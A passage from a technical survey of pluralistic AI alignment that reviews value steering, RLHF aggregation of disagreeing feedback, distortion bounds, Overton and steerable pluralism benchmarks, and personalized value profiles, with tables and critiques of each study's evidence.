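| Llama 3.2 3B | Average over many pairs (CAA) | 5.9 | 14.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Single pair | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Main axis of variation | 3.7 | 7.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Average over many pairs (CAA) | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Single pair | 1.6 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Main axis of variation | 1.0 | 4.2 |

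The correction helped in every row, and it also added 4.7 points for CAA directions in Qwen2.5 7B. But the effects were smaller in the 8B Llama model than in the 3B one, and the corrected CAA result was 3.4 instead of 14.0. Two models are too few to establish a trend, especially since the smaller one is distilled. The 8B test also used only 100 questions, half as many as the 3B test. Still, the smaller effects are a reason not to expect the 3B result in a large model.

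Most of the improvement comes from suppressing the other values. In the 3B model with CAA directions, the correction raised the win rate on the intended value only from 55.2 to 56.8 percent, while the average for the other values fell from 49.4 to 42.9 percent. A rate below 50 percent means that the steered answers emphasize those values less than ordinary answers do. In one example, the model was steered toward accuracy when a tenant asked how to get a landlord to install better insulation. The uncorrected answer covered cost savings and property value. The corrected answer included instructions to inspect the attic, take photographs and measure the insulation, and its emphasis on economics fell from 3 to 0 out of 5. The correction made the steering more specific, but it removed the financial argument, which may be the one that persuades a landlord.

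The correction can remove only the side effects that come from similarity between directions, so many will remain if similarity explains as little as Ong and colleagues found. But the correction became more useful as the number of values grew. In the 3B model with eight or ten values, uncorrected steering raised the other values more than the intended one. With the correction, the net effect was 9.0 points for eight values and 6.7 for ten.

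In *VIAS*, Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the overlap by choosing better pairs. They used 21 values that an employer might set for its chatbot, such as confidentiality and innovation, and workplace scenarios that each involve several of them. When they contrasted answers that followed all the relevant values with answers that violated them all, the directions for different values were almost identical (average cosines of 0.91 to 0.94), because each direction mostly captured compliance in general.

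VIAS instead generates two answers to the same scenario, one from a prompt that lists all the relevant values and one from a prompt that omits one of them. It keeps the pair only if a judge finds that the first answer follows the omitted value, the second doesn't, and both follow at least half of the other values. Of nearly 3,000 candidate pairs per model, 384 to 803 passed. The table shows how often each model followed every relevant value (in percent) and how much the directions still overlap (average absolute cosine).

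| Model | Neither | VIAS only | Prompt only | Both | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.8 | 62.4 | 67.4 | 69.6 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.9 | 66.1 | 72.1 | 75.2 | 0.10 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 61.6 | 66.2 | 60.5 | 72.6 | 0.45 |

Combining the prompt with steering did best in all three models, but its advantage over the prompt alone was not statistically significant in Qwen or Mistral. The gain was large in Phi, though it disappeared when the team steered at a different layer. Phi's directions also overlapped by far the most, so separating the values can't be the main reason steering helped it.

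For the VIAS results in the table, the team combined the directions into one vector and added it in every scenario, so they didn't control values individually. A version that used only the directions for the values relevant to each scenario did slightly worse in all three models, although it also weighted the directions differently.

Mittal and colleagues tested whether they could steer one value without changing the others. They divided the average change in compliance with the intended value by the average size of the changes in the others, and got −0.53 for Qwen, −0.14 for Mistral and 0.45 for Phi. They conclude that less overlap doesn't by itself give independent control. The test is harsh because it used only 16 scenarios per value, so a single changed verdict moves a value's compliance by 6 points, and random changes in the other values can't cancel out when only their size counts.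 But noise in the other values can't explain the negative ratios, which mean that compliance with the intended value itself fell on average in Qwen and Mistral.

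## Training on feedback from people who disagree

Steering leaves a model's parameters unchanged. To change its values permanently, developers train it further, usually on people's comparisons between answers. When people disagree about which answer is better, the training method determines whose preferences the model reflects, often without anyone choosing this deliberately.

### From a 60–40 split to near-unanimity

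The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The fitted scores are the ones that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose 60 percent of people think the user should report her friend's false expense claims (A), and 40 percent think she should talk to the friend first (B). The formula has to give 0.6, so

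r_A − r_B = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

The gap would be the same if everyone were nearly indifferent and chose A six times out of ten. The reward model therefore keeps the 60–40 split but loses information about who disagrees and how strongly.

The split usually disappears in the next stage, when developers train the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for departing from the starting model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the ideal result of this training, which in terms of the penalty weight λ is

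P_trained(y) ∝ P_start(y) × e^(r(y)/λ)

If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, the odds of A after training are 1.5^(1/λ):

- A weight of 0.1 gives odds of 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, so the model answers A 98 percent of the time.
- A weight of 0.5 gives 2.25 to 1, or 69 percent.
- A weight of 1 gives 1.5 to 1, or 60 percent.

A weight of 1 preserves the split only because the starting model was equally likely to give either answer. If it had answered A 80 percent of the time, training would raise its odds of answering A from 4 to 1 to 6 to 1 (4 × 1.5), or 86 percent. Developers therefore can't get distributional pluralism just by setting the weight to 1.

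With three or more answers, one set of scores may not fit all the comparisons. Halpern and colleagues explain that the fitted rewards then rank answers by Borda score, the average share of people who prefer an answer to a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose the 60 percent rank reporting first, talking second and staying out of it last, while the 40 percent rank talking first, staying out of it second and reporting last.

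| Answer | Preferred to reporting (%) | Preferred to talking (%) | Preferred to staying out (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report her | – | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Talk to her first | 40 | – | 100 | 70 |
| Stay out of it | 40 | 0 | – | 20 |

Talking gets the highest reward, although 60 percent of people prefer reporting. With equal starting odds and a weight of 0.1, the trained model would recommend talking about 95 percent of the time. This may be a sensible compromise, but it depends on including the option of staying out, which nobody ranks first. Without that option, reporting would get the highest reward. Halpern and colleagues describe a related problem in which adding near-copies of an answer to the comparisons can change the rewards.

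Many developers reduce each comparison to a majority vote before fitting the rewards, so a 60–40 split counts the same as a unanimous choice. Reporting then ranks first because a majority prefers it to each of the other two options. This step changes the voting rule to the Copeland rule, though it may look like routine data cleaning.

### Protecting the worst-off group

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that voting theory should inform decisions about feedback, including who gives it. One option is to fit separate rewards for groups that disagree.

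Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, learn a reward model for each group of people without knowing the groups in advance. They start with several reward models, assign each person to the one that best predicts their choices, refit each model to the people assigned to it, and repeat. While training the language model, they repeatedly find the group with the lowest expected reward and train toward that group's preferences.

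Suppose one group gives answer A a reward of 1 and answer B a reward of 0, and the other group does the reverse. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, the method would have it give each one half the time, whether the groups are split 60–40 or 99–1. This protects minorities but doesn't match the population's proportions, and the result depends heavily on how people are divided into groups.

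Identifying the worst-off group is also hard. Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, so adding 5 to all of one group's scores would fit its choices equally well but could make the other group look worse off every time. The method therefore needs a common scale for the groups, and the choice of scale partly determines which group the method protects.

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove what they call an impossibility result for a single reward. They measure how much worse a group does under the shared model than under a model trained only for that group. This loss has a lower bound that rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data falls. The proof assumes that rewards are linear in a fixed set of features. The result is a good reason to expect minorities to lose out, but it doesn't favor the paper's own method over others, because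 no single model can be ideal for two groups that want opposite answers.

The main experiment used Tulu2 7B, with GPT-4 simulating annotators from two groups. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70.4 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 48.8 percent, slightly worse than a coin flip, when the first group was twice as large, and to 42.0 percent when it was ten times as large.

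The evidence for the remedy is weaker. On three datasets, the second group preferred the MaxMin model's answers to the original model's in 60.0, 56.0 and 55.6 percent of comparisons, as judged by GPT-4. With a single reward trained on ten-to-one data, the rates were only 45 to 46 percent. But the MaxMin model appears to have been trained on equal groups, and the single reward reached 52.0, 54.0 and 52.6 percent when it was too, so the fair difference is 2 to 8 points. With 50 test prompts, each rate has a standard error of about 7 points. Balancing the data might therefore achieve much of the benefit with less computation. *MPO* (2025) notes that MaxMin training can be unstable and takes a lot of computation because it needs several reward models.

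### Guarantees about average satisfaction

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask whether training on comparisons satisfies people on average. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any permitted model could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that people may get only half the average utility they could have had.

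They assume that each person's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and that people choose between answers by a Bradley–Terry formula applied to their own utilities. A parameter β sets how reliably choices follow utilities. At β = 5, a person picks an answer with utility 1 over one with utility 0 in 99 percent of choices, but picks an answer with utility 0.1 over one with utility 0 in only 62 percent.

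If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 2.5 at β = 5. To see why, suppose 20 percent of people get a utility of 1 from answer A and nothing from any other answer. The remaining 80 percent get 0.1 from each of the others and nothing from A. Against any other answer, A wins 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.38 ≈ 50 percent of the time. Every comparison looks like a tie, although A's average utility is 0.20 and that of each other answer is 0.08. If there are many answers, a method that sees only these ties will nearly always miss A.

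Nash learning from human feedback, which uses no reward model, achieves the lowest possible distortion. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. When choices are very reliable, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about twice as high, even with no limit on how far the model may move from its starting point. With such a limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. This can happen when most comparisons involve answers that the starting model rarely gives, which makes the rewards inaccurate for the answers it usually gives.

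A model can have a high average without being pluralistic. If there were no limit on how far it could move from the starting model, Nash learning would always recommend reporting the friend, because reporting beats each alternative 60–40. The guarantee also weakens as people more reliably choose the answer they prefer. If they always choose it, however slight the preference, their choices don't indicate how much they care, and the guarantee no longer ensures anything.

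These theorems don't involve the number of parameters, so they apply at any model size where their assumptions hold. They treat one prompt at a time and assume that training finds the best permitted mix of answers. A larger model may come closer to that ideal, but Gölz and colleagues didn't train any models to test this.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the best possible guarantee to every group on a list, including overlapping groups such as parents and people who work from home. The method can give different answers to different users, but it requires information about which groups each user belongs to. Small groups also need more data, because the error for each group depends on how many comparisons come from it.

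They didn't train a language model either. They tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using six groups selected partly because some had unusual preferences. With the method, the worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning and 1.12 for serving the coffees at random. Nash learning, which learns from the whole population, was therefore worse for that group than random choice. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 kinds of people rating six explanations of why the sky is blue. The method scored 1.07, Nash learning 1.36 and random answers 1.74. Two of the six explanations were false, which helps explain why random answers did so badly. Neither test shows how the method would work on open-ended prompts with many possible answers.

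### Feedback from real raters

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied disagreement among real people. Its 1,095 participants, almost all from the United States and Germany, each rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, giving 27,375 ratings. About three people rated each answer, and they disagreed in 85 percent of cases.

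Some of the disagreement was between demographic groups, but these differences were smaller than the paper's percentages suggest. The paper says that men rated answers as 18 percent less toxic than women did, which is a difference in odds. If a woman had a 50 percent chance of calling an answer toxic, a comparable man would have about a 45 percent chance. Similarly, Black participants' "44 percent higher" ratings of emotional awareness would turn a 50 percent chance into 59 percent.

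The team then trained seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on different versions of the ratings, and used GPT-4o mini to score the models' answers. Most of the training used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons between answers without a separate reward model. The alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), generates several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table shows how much toxicity changed from before this training, where 0.01 is one percentage point.

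| What varied | Version | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | Five points | −0.242 |
| Rating scale | Three points | −0.225 |
| Rating scale | Two points | −0.198 |
| Disagreement | Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Disagreement | Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Disagreement | Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Disagreement | One rater's answer | −0.146 |
| Disagreement | Unanimous cases only | −0.039 |
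| Algorithm, trained on two qualities | DPO | −0.159 |
| Algorithm, trained on two qualities | GRPO | −0.020 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is useful information, but the versions they compare also differ in the amount of data. Keeping every rating provides about three times as many labels as a majority vote, and only about one in seven cases is unanimous. Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer because both give one label per answer. Averaging still did clearly better, which supports keeping the strength of people's judgments. The poor result for unanimous cases may largely reflect a lack of data. The two-point scale also lost some data because it excluded neutral ratings.

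Who gave the ratings had a smaller effect. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by a further 0.035. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 0.046.

These last results need care because they rely on scores from GPT-4o mini. Those scores matched two experts' judgments 85 percent of the time on a sample of 50 answers, but the experts may not share the standards of every group. A model trained on Black participants' ratings could suit them better and still score lower. The study didn't ask each group to compare the models, so it shows that different ratings produce different models, but not that any group prefers the model trained on its own ratings. It also combines the results for all seven models, so it doesn't show whether the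 effects change with size.

### Training toward a simulated citizen assembly

*Utility Engineering* tried to change a model's preferences directly, so that its choices between outcomes would match those of a citizen assembly, a group of people selected at random to represent the public. The assembly was simulated. Llama 3.3 70B generated the responses of six citizens for each of 12,746 questions, using profiles based on census data on age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, income, marital status and state.

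They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the share of citizens p who chose A over B, by minimizing

−p ln P(A) − (1 − p) ln P(B)

The first term of the loss is lowest when P(A), the model's probability of choosing A, equals p, the share of the assembly that prefers A. If 60 percent of the assembly prefers A, this term trains the model to choose A 60 percent of the time, whereas RLHF with a weak penalty would push it toward always choosing A. A second term kept the model's activations on ordinary text close to their original values.

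On 2,550 questions left out of training, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. Like the held-out pairs in the team's coherence tests, these questions were new pairings of familiar outcomes. The model's political bias also fell visibly. It named its highest-utility option on 30.0 percent of open questions, down from 36.6 percent, so the new preferences still carried over to free answers, though somewhat less often.

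Agreement with the majority doesn't show that the model learned the size of the minority, which the training formula was designed to teach. Six votes are also too few to measure a split accurately. If 60 percent of a large population prefers A, a random group of six has a majority for A 54 percent of the time, ties 28 percent of the time and favors B 18 percent of the time.

Adding more simulated citizens would reduce this noise but wouldn't make them more like real people. The team assigned each citizen to the Democrats or Republicans at random, so the assembly had no independents and lacked the usual links between party and background. The team also gave the model uneven instructions, telling it not to assume far-left views for Democrats and not to assume moderate views for Republicans. And the citizens only voted, whereas members of a real assembly also hear evidence and discuss it. The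 experiment shows that a small model can learn preferences supplied by a larger one, but testing whether those preferences resemble the public's would require votes from real people.

### Values and surface features

A model can learn the wrong thing even from real and representative feedback. If people prefer answers that are both kind and formal, a model could learn to be formal instead of kind. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested which of these cues models follow.

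Each prompt describes a user's past choices between AI assistants, in which each value always occurs with the same surface feature. For example, the user might always choose an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally over one that promotes justice and writes informally. The test question then swaps the surface features, so one assistant avoids harm but writes informally, and the other promotes justice but writes formally. The model has to predict which one the user would choose. The values include five from Schwartz's theory and six moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross.

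Across about 105,000 answers, the nine models followed the value only 30 percent of the time. The table shows each model's rate and how it changed when the model reasoned step by step or was told to follow the underlying value.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Told to follow the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
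| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

The smaller model had the higher rate in three of five comparisons within families, and the average difference was 0.07. Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that scaling doesn't help. That seems right for these models, but the evidence that the rate declines with size is weak. The evidence depends heavily on Llama 3 and GPT-4.1 nano, and Gemini shows the opposite pattern. The closed models' sizes are unknown, and all nine models are much less capable than the leading models of late 2026.

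The rate of 0.30 also isn't an error rate, because the user's past choices fit both explanations perfectly and some people do care about formal writing. Giving the model 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference, as we would expect when no example separates the two cues. The team had people check that the options expressed the intended values, but these checks don't show which cue people would follow in the same test.

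The result with explicit instructions is more worrying, because the model followed the value only 33 percent of the time on average even though it had been told to. When told which values were at stake, models matched them to the options accurately. The difficulty therefore seems to be inferring a value from a series of choices.

The benchmark puts its examples in the prompt and doesn't train the models, so it is only indirect evidence about reward models. But the same ambiguity can arise in training data. If one group's preferred answers are also longer or more formal, a separate reward for that group may capture the group's taste in writing instead of its values. Developers can reduce this risk by collecting comparisons in which the answer that matches the group's values is not the one in its preferred style, and by testing the reward on such cases before using it to train a model.

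## Presenting many views or following a chosen one

A model that gives everyone the same recommendation will leave some people unrepresented, however carefully developers combine their feedback. A model can avoid this by presenting the range of reasonable views (Overton pluralism) or by answering from a perspective that someone specifies (steerable pluralism).

### Coverage and validity

To score a response that presents several views, Wu and Bodhwani compare it with a reference set of views that people support:

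coverage = matching views / views that people support

validity = matching views / views that the model gives

Suppose people support five views about the friend's false expense claims. A model gives eight views, and four of them match. Its coverage is 4/5 = 0.8 and its validity is 4/8 = 0.5.

Validity matters because a model can raise its coverage just by listing more views. If it gave 20 views that included all five, its coverage would be perfect, but the user would have to read 15 views that nobody holds. The scorer also has to merge paraphrases, or one view in three wordings would count as three. Models are unreliable at this. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from online debates and Reddit discussions, found that they overestimate the number of distinct viewpoints.

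### OvertonBench

Coverage requires a list of the views people hold. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, got such a list by asking a representative sample of 1,208 people in the United States. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 questions about politics, religion, work, family and similar topics. Each participant answered three questions. For each one, they wrote down their view, voted on at least ten statements by other participants, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the responses of eight models represented their view.

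The team used the votes to sort participants into groups with similar opinions. A response covers a group's view if the group's average rating is at least 4, and a model's score is the average share of groups its responses cover. On gun control, for example, the team found six views. A response that covered only the most common one (61 percent of participants) and a mixed position (5 percent) would score 2/6 = 0.33. A version of the score that weights each view by its share of participants would give 0.66.

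Adjusted for question difficulty, the eight models' scores ranged from 0.35 (Gemma 3 27B) to 0.42 (DeepSeek V3), and only Gemma's differed significantly from the average. The ranking also depended on the topic. OpenAI's o4-mini came first on the 15 political questions and second to last on the other 45, while DeepSeek V3 came last on the political questions and first on the others. Because the models come from different families and generations, we can learn almost nothing about the effect of size from these scores.

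A model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have a weighted score of 0.52, because that group contained 52 percent of participants on average. Seven of the eight models scored less than that, so siding with the majority doesn't by itself explain their low scores.

The smaller groups make the scores noisy. About 60 people answered each question, and those outside the largest group were split into six or seven groups of about four, so whether a model covers a minority view often depends on four people's ratings. The score rises to 0.69, the study's most hopeful result, if a view counts as covered when any of the eight models covers it. But with eight attempts and four raters, some groups will reach an average rating of 4 by luck, so combining the models would probably help less than that score suggests.

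The score measures coverage but not validity, so inventing views does not directly lower it. The results are also limited to the United States. Wu and Bodhwani found no eligible study up to October 2026 that measured Overton pluralism separately by country or demographic group.

Because human studies are slow and expensive, the team tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict a participant's ratings on the political questions from what that participant had written and how they had rated other responses. The team reports an average rank correlation of 0.88 between human and automated scores, but this overstates how well Gemini ranks models. Each test replaced the human ratings for only one of the eight models, so the two rankings shared seven scores and were bound to mostly agree. Comparing all eight predicted scores with the eight human ones gives a rank correlation of only about 0.26. The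 biggest error is for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranks first in the predictions and seventh in the human ratings. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since the human scores rest on 15 questions and lie close together. Still, automated scores on this benchmark are better for spotting large differences than for ranking similar models.

### Modular Pluralism

An early attempt to build a pluralistic system was Modular Pluralism, which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2024. A main model works with several smaller community models, each trained on text that reflects a particular perspective or culture. The system has three modes:

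- **Overton:** Each community model comments on the question, and the main model summarizes the comments in one response.
- **Steerable:** The main model picks the community model that best fits the requested perspective and bases its answer on that model's comment.
- **Distributional:** Each community model gives a probability for every possible answer, and the system combines them using a weight for each community.

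The method needs text from each community but no labeled answers to the questions users will ask. Changing the weights won't include a community that has no model, but developers can add that community by training another small model.

Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025), in *VITAL*, tested the system on health questions. The Overton part of their benchmark has 1,649 situations, such as refusing a vaccination. Each has about seven relevant values, such as autonomy and the duty to protect others. A second model checks whether each sentence of a response supports one of these values. The table shows the percentage of values that the tuned version of each model covered when it received only the situation, when the prompt also asked for diverse views, and when it served as the main model in Modular Pluralism.

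| Model | No instruction | Pluralism prompt | Modular Pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.8 | 22.9 | 15.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 19.4 | 33.0 | 14.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 20.8 | 23.7 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.4 | 34.4 | 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 31.3 | 29.4 | 25.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 38.6 | 40.6 | 22.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.9 | 27.4 | 24.5 |
| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 32.2 | 18.1 |

The prompt, which requires no training data, beat Modular Pluralism in every row. For the versions without alignment training, however, Modular Pluralism beat the prompt in two of eight cases. Prompting or no instruction also did best on VITAL's steerable questions, but Modular Pluralism was more competitive on the distributional ones.

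Larger models brought no clear gain. Without an instruction, Llama 2 covered about 20 percent of the values at all three sizes, and with one, the middle size did best. In Qwen2.5, the smaller model was slightly ahead in both conditions. Only Modular Pluralism had its best score at the largest size in both families, and the differences were about 3 points. This is reasonable evidence that size alone didn't help these models, but they date from 2023 and 2024 and only one family was tested at three sizes, so newer models might still gain from size.

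Part of the prompt's advantage may come from length. Because scoring is done sentence by sentence, a longer response has more chances to match a value. With Llama 2 13B, the prompted responses averaged 15.3 sentences and the Modular Pluralism responses averaged 6.7. Per sentence, Modular Pluralism covered slightly more than the prompt in six of the eight models, but that comparison isn't fair either, since long responses repeat themselves. With ChatGPT as the main model, however, people and GPT-4 also favored the prompt over Modular Pluralism when they compared pairs of responses to 100 questions.

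A more basic problem is that the main model apparently drops many of the community models' views when it summarizes their comments. Together, the comments covered 47.8 percent of the values, while the final responses covered at most 25.1 percent. Shetty and colleagues attribute this partly to the main model's tendency to favor comments in certain positions. Six copies of an ordinary model, each told to play a different role, achieved almost the same coverage as the community models (44.2 percent), which suggests that the community models' special training adds little here.

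Health questions may be an unusually hard test for Modular Pluralism, since none of its community models specialized in health. In a later test on general moral situations, with Qwen3 14B as the main model, it did as well as GPT-5.4 with a pluralism prompt. The two tests used different main models and different scoring, so the contrast could have several causes, but it is still a good reason not to assume that prompting beats Modular Pluralism on every subject. The broader lesson of the health result is that a complicated system may do worse than one extra sentence in the prompt, so every study should include that comparison.

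### Reinforcement learning for coverage

In the later test, reported in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained a single model to present many views without being asked. Their data came from ValuePrism, a collection of everyday situations with perspectives that a language model wrote and people reviewed. They removed duplicates and had a language model add perspectives until every situation had at least five.

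The model first learns a fixed format, a list of perspectives followed by a summary, from 16,000 examples generated by Qwen3 14B. The team then trains it with GRPO, which reinforces responses with above-average rewards. A response can earn up to 1.5 points for coverage, 0.3 for uniqueness and 0.2 for format. To measure coverage, a similarity model pairs each perspective in the response with at most one reference perspective, so a vague statement can't earn credit for several. Uniqueness is the share of the response's perspectives that are distinct.

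The uniqueness reward was necessary. Without it, the model kept producing longer responses during training to raise its coverage. But too much weight on uniqueness was harmful. When it counted as much as coverage, the 3-billion-parameter model's score on situations with five reference perspectives fell from 54.6 to 43.7.

The reward has no term for validity. In the example with five supported views, a model that listed only the four matching ones would get the same reward as one that also listed four distinct views nobody holds. The method could therefore train a model to invent views, especially since a language model wrote the reference perspectives.

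The table compares the trained models with models given a pluralism prompt. The first score, from 0 to 100, is for new situations from the team's own dataset. The second is a coverage score on an adjusted version of OvertonBench, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

| Model | Method | Own test | OvertonBench (automated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Prompt | 24.1 | 0.295 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Trained | 43.9 | 0.342 |
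| Qwen2.5 3B | Prompt | 27.2 | 0.326 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Trained | 46.7 | 0.359 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Prompt | 21.2 | 0.394 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Trained | 45.6 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3 8B | Prompt | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3 8B | Trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Prompt | 34.0 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4 | Prompt | 39.2 | 0.441 |
| Modular Pluralism (Qwen3 14B) | – | 39.2 | 0.389 |

On the team's own test, even the trained model with 1.5 billion parameters beat GPT-5.4. The prompted models tended to write more, so length doesn't explain this. However, training used situations from the same dataset and taught the models to phrase perspectives the way the references do. On OvertonBench, which wasn't used in training, GPT-5.4 came first. Training still raised the scores of all four small models there by 0.03 to 0.09, and two of them slightly passed GPT-OSS-20B. Automated scores rank similar models poorly, so differences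 this small don't show which model is better.

Fu and colleagues compared only two sizes within a family. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did slightly better than the 1.5-billion one on both tests, with or without training. Training helped both sizes about equally on the team's own test (about 20 points) but helped the larger model less on OvertonBench (0.033, compared with 0.047 for the smaller one). Whether training would improve a model as capable as GPT-5.4 remains untested.

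### Following a specified perspective

A model can change its answer when someone names a perspective without representing that perspective well. Suppose 60 percent of a group would report the friend, and a model recommends reporting 50 percent of the time by default. When told to answer as a member of the group, it recommends reporting 95 percent of the time. This moves in the right direction, but the error grows from 10 points to 35. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend measuring the model's distance from the human answers before and after steering, then subtracting the second from the first. Here the result is 10 − 35 = −25, so the instruction produced a stereotype. They also recommend including questions on which groups hardly differ, because a model that relies on stereotypes will show false differences there.

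Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, compared several ways to make Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B follow a perspective, using two tasks. In the first, based on ValuePrism, the model decides whether a perspective such as the right to life supports an action, opposes it or does neither. In the second, based on Pew Research Center surveys, it predicts the most common answer in a demographic group, such as liberals.

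The simplest method prompted the model to reason step by step. Another trained it on the correct answers alone. Two more trained it on written reasoning followed by the answer, one using reasoning from the dataset and the other using reasoning from GPT-4.1 mini. The last was reinforcement learning with checkable answers, in which the model writes its own reasoning and gets a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The table shows accuracy in percent.

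| Method | Llama, values | Qwen, values | Llama, surveys | Qwen, surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 62.4 | 65.5 | 53.5 | 55.7 |
| Training on answers only | 77.1 | 78.8 | 67.7 | 69.4 |
| Training on the dataset's reasoning | 78.7 | 79.4 | – | – |
| Training on GPT-4.1 mini's reasoning | 76.9 | 76.1 | 65.8 | 66.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 81.1 | 81.3 | 72.3 | 70.2 |

Reinforcement learning did best in every column, but most of the improvement over prompting came from having labeled answers. Training on answers alone added 13 to 15 points, and reinforcement learning added another 1 to 5. With Llama, reinforcement learning matched the other training methods using only 10 to 20 percent of the examples on the value task and 25 to 30 percent on the surveys. The small trained models were also more accurate than a prompted GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, which reached 76.5 percent on the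 value task and 66.3 percent on the surveys. GPT-4.1 was slightly ahead on the value task when each answer category was given equal weight (72.3, compared with 71.9 for Qwen).

Zhang and colleagues describe the dataset's reasoning as human-written, but Fu and colleagues report that a language model generated its perspectives. The comparison may therefore be between two kinds of machine-written explanation, and it provides little evidence about whether people's own reasons would be better training material.

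Modular Pluralism reached 63.3 percent on the value task with Llama 3 8B, hardly better than the prompt. But it can work on new subjects without labels, while the trained models need labeled examples from the same kind of task. Zhang and colleagues don't expect their method to beat Modular Pluralism without those examples.

The survey task also rewards a form of stereotyping. If 55 percent of liberals choose an answer, a model gets full credit by giving that answer every time it responds as a liberal, even though the other 45 percent chose differently. High accuracy shows that the model has learned the most common answer in a group, but not that it can represent the range of views within the group.

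Reinforcement learning also made the models' reasoning harder to interpret. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read Llama's reasoning without knowing the assigned perspective and tried to infer the answer. It succeeded on 70 percent of the survey questions when Llama had been trained with reinforcement learning, and on 95 percent when Llama had been trained on GPT-4.1 mini's reasoning. In a sample of 20 failures, the reasoning always discussed several views before the model chose one. Discussing several views may be good, but a user learns less about why the model attributed an opinion to her group.

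Both models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the study can't show whether the ranking of the methods changes with size. A larger model may need less training because it has learned more about each perspective from text, as GPT-4.1's results suggest.

### Personal value profiles

Demographic labels give little information about any one person, so Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, adapted advice to individuals. They used a 57-item questionnaire that measures the 19 values in Schwartz's refined theory. From 959 people in the United States, they chose 152 profiles that differed as much as possible. A language model wrote 1,501 requests for advice in which two values conflict.

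For each request, a classifier gives every value v a relevance of 0, 0.5 or 1. The method multiplies this by the user's score for the value, measured relative to her own average, and selects the two values with the highest products:

priority of v = user's score for v × relevance of v

Suppose a user scores 1.0 above her average on benevolence, 0.4 above it on conformity and 0.5 below it on universalism. If the relevances for the question about the friend are 1, 0.5 and 1, the priorities are 1.0, 0.2 and −0.5. The method selects benevolence and conformity.

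It can apply these values in three ways. A prompt can name and define them, and name relevant values to play down, such as universalism here. Steering can add a direction for each value. An adapter, a small set of extra weights, can be trained for each value while the original parameters stay fixed. Steering and adapters both need pairs of answers that do and don't express each value, while the prompt needs only the profile.

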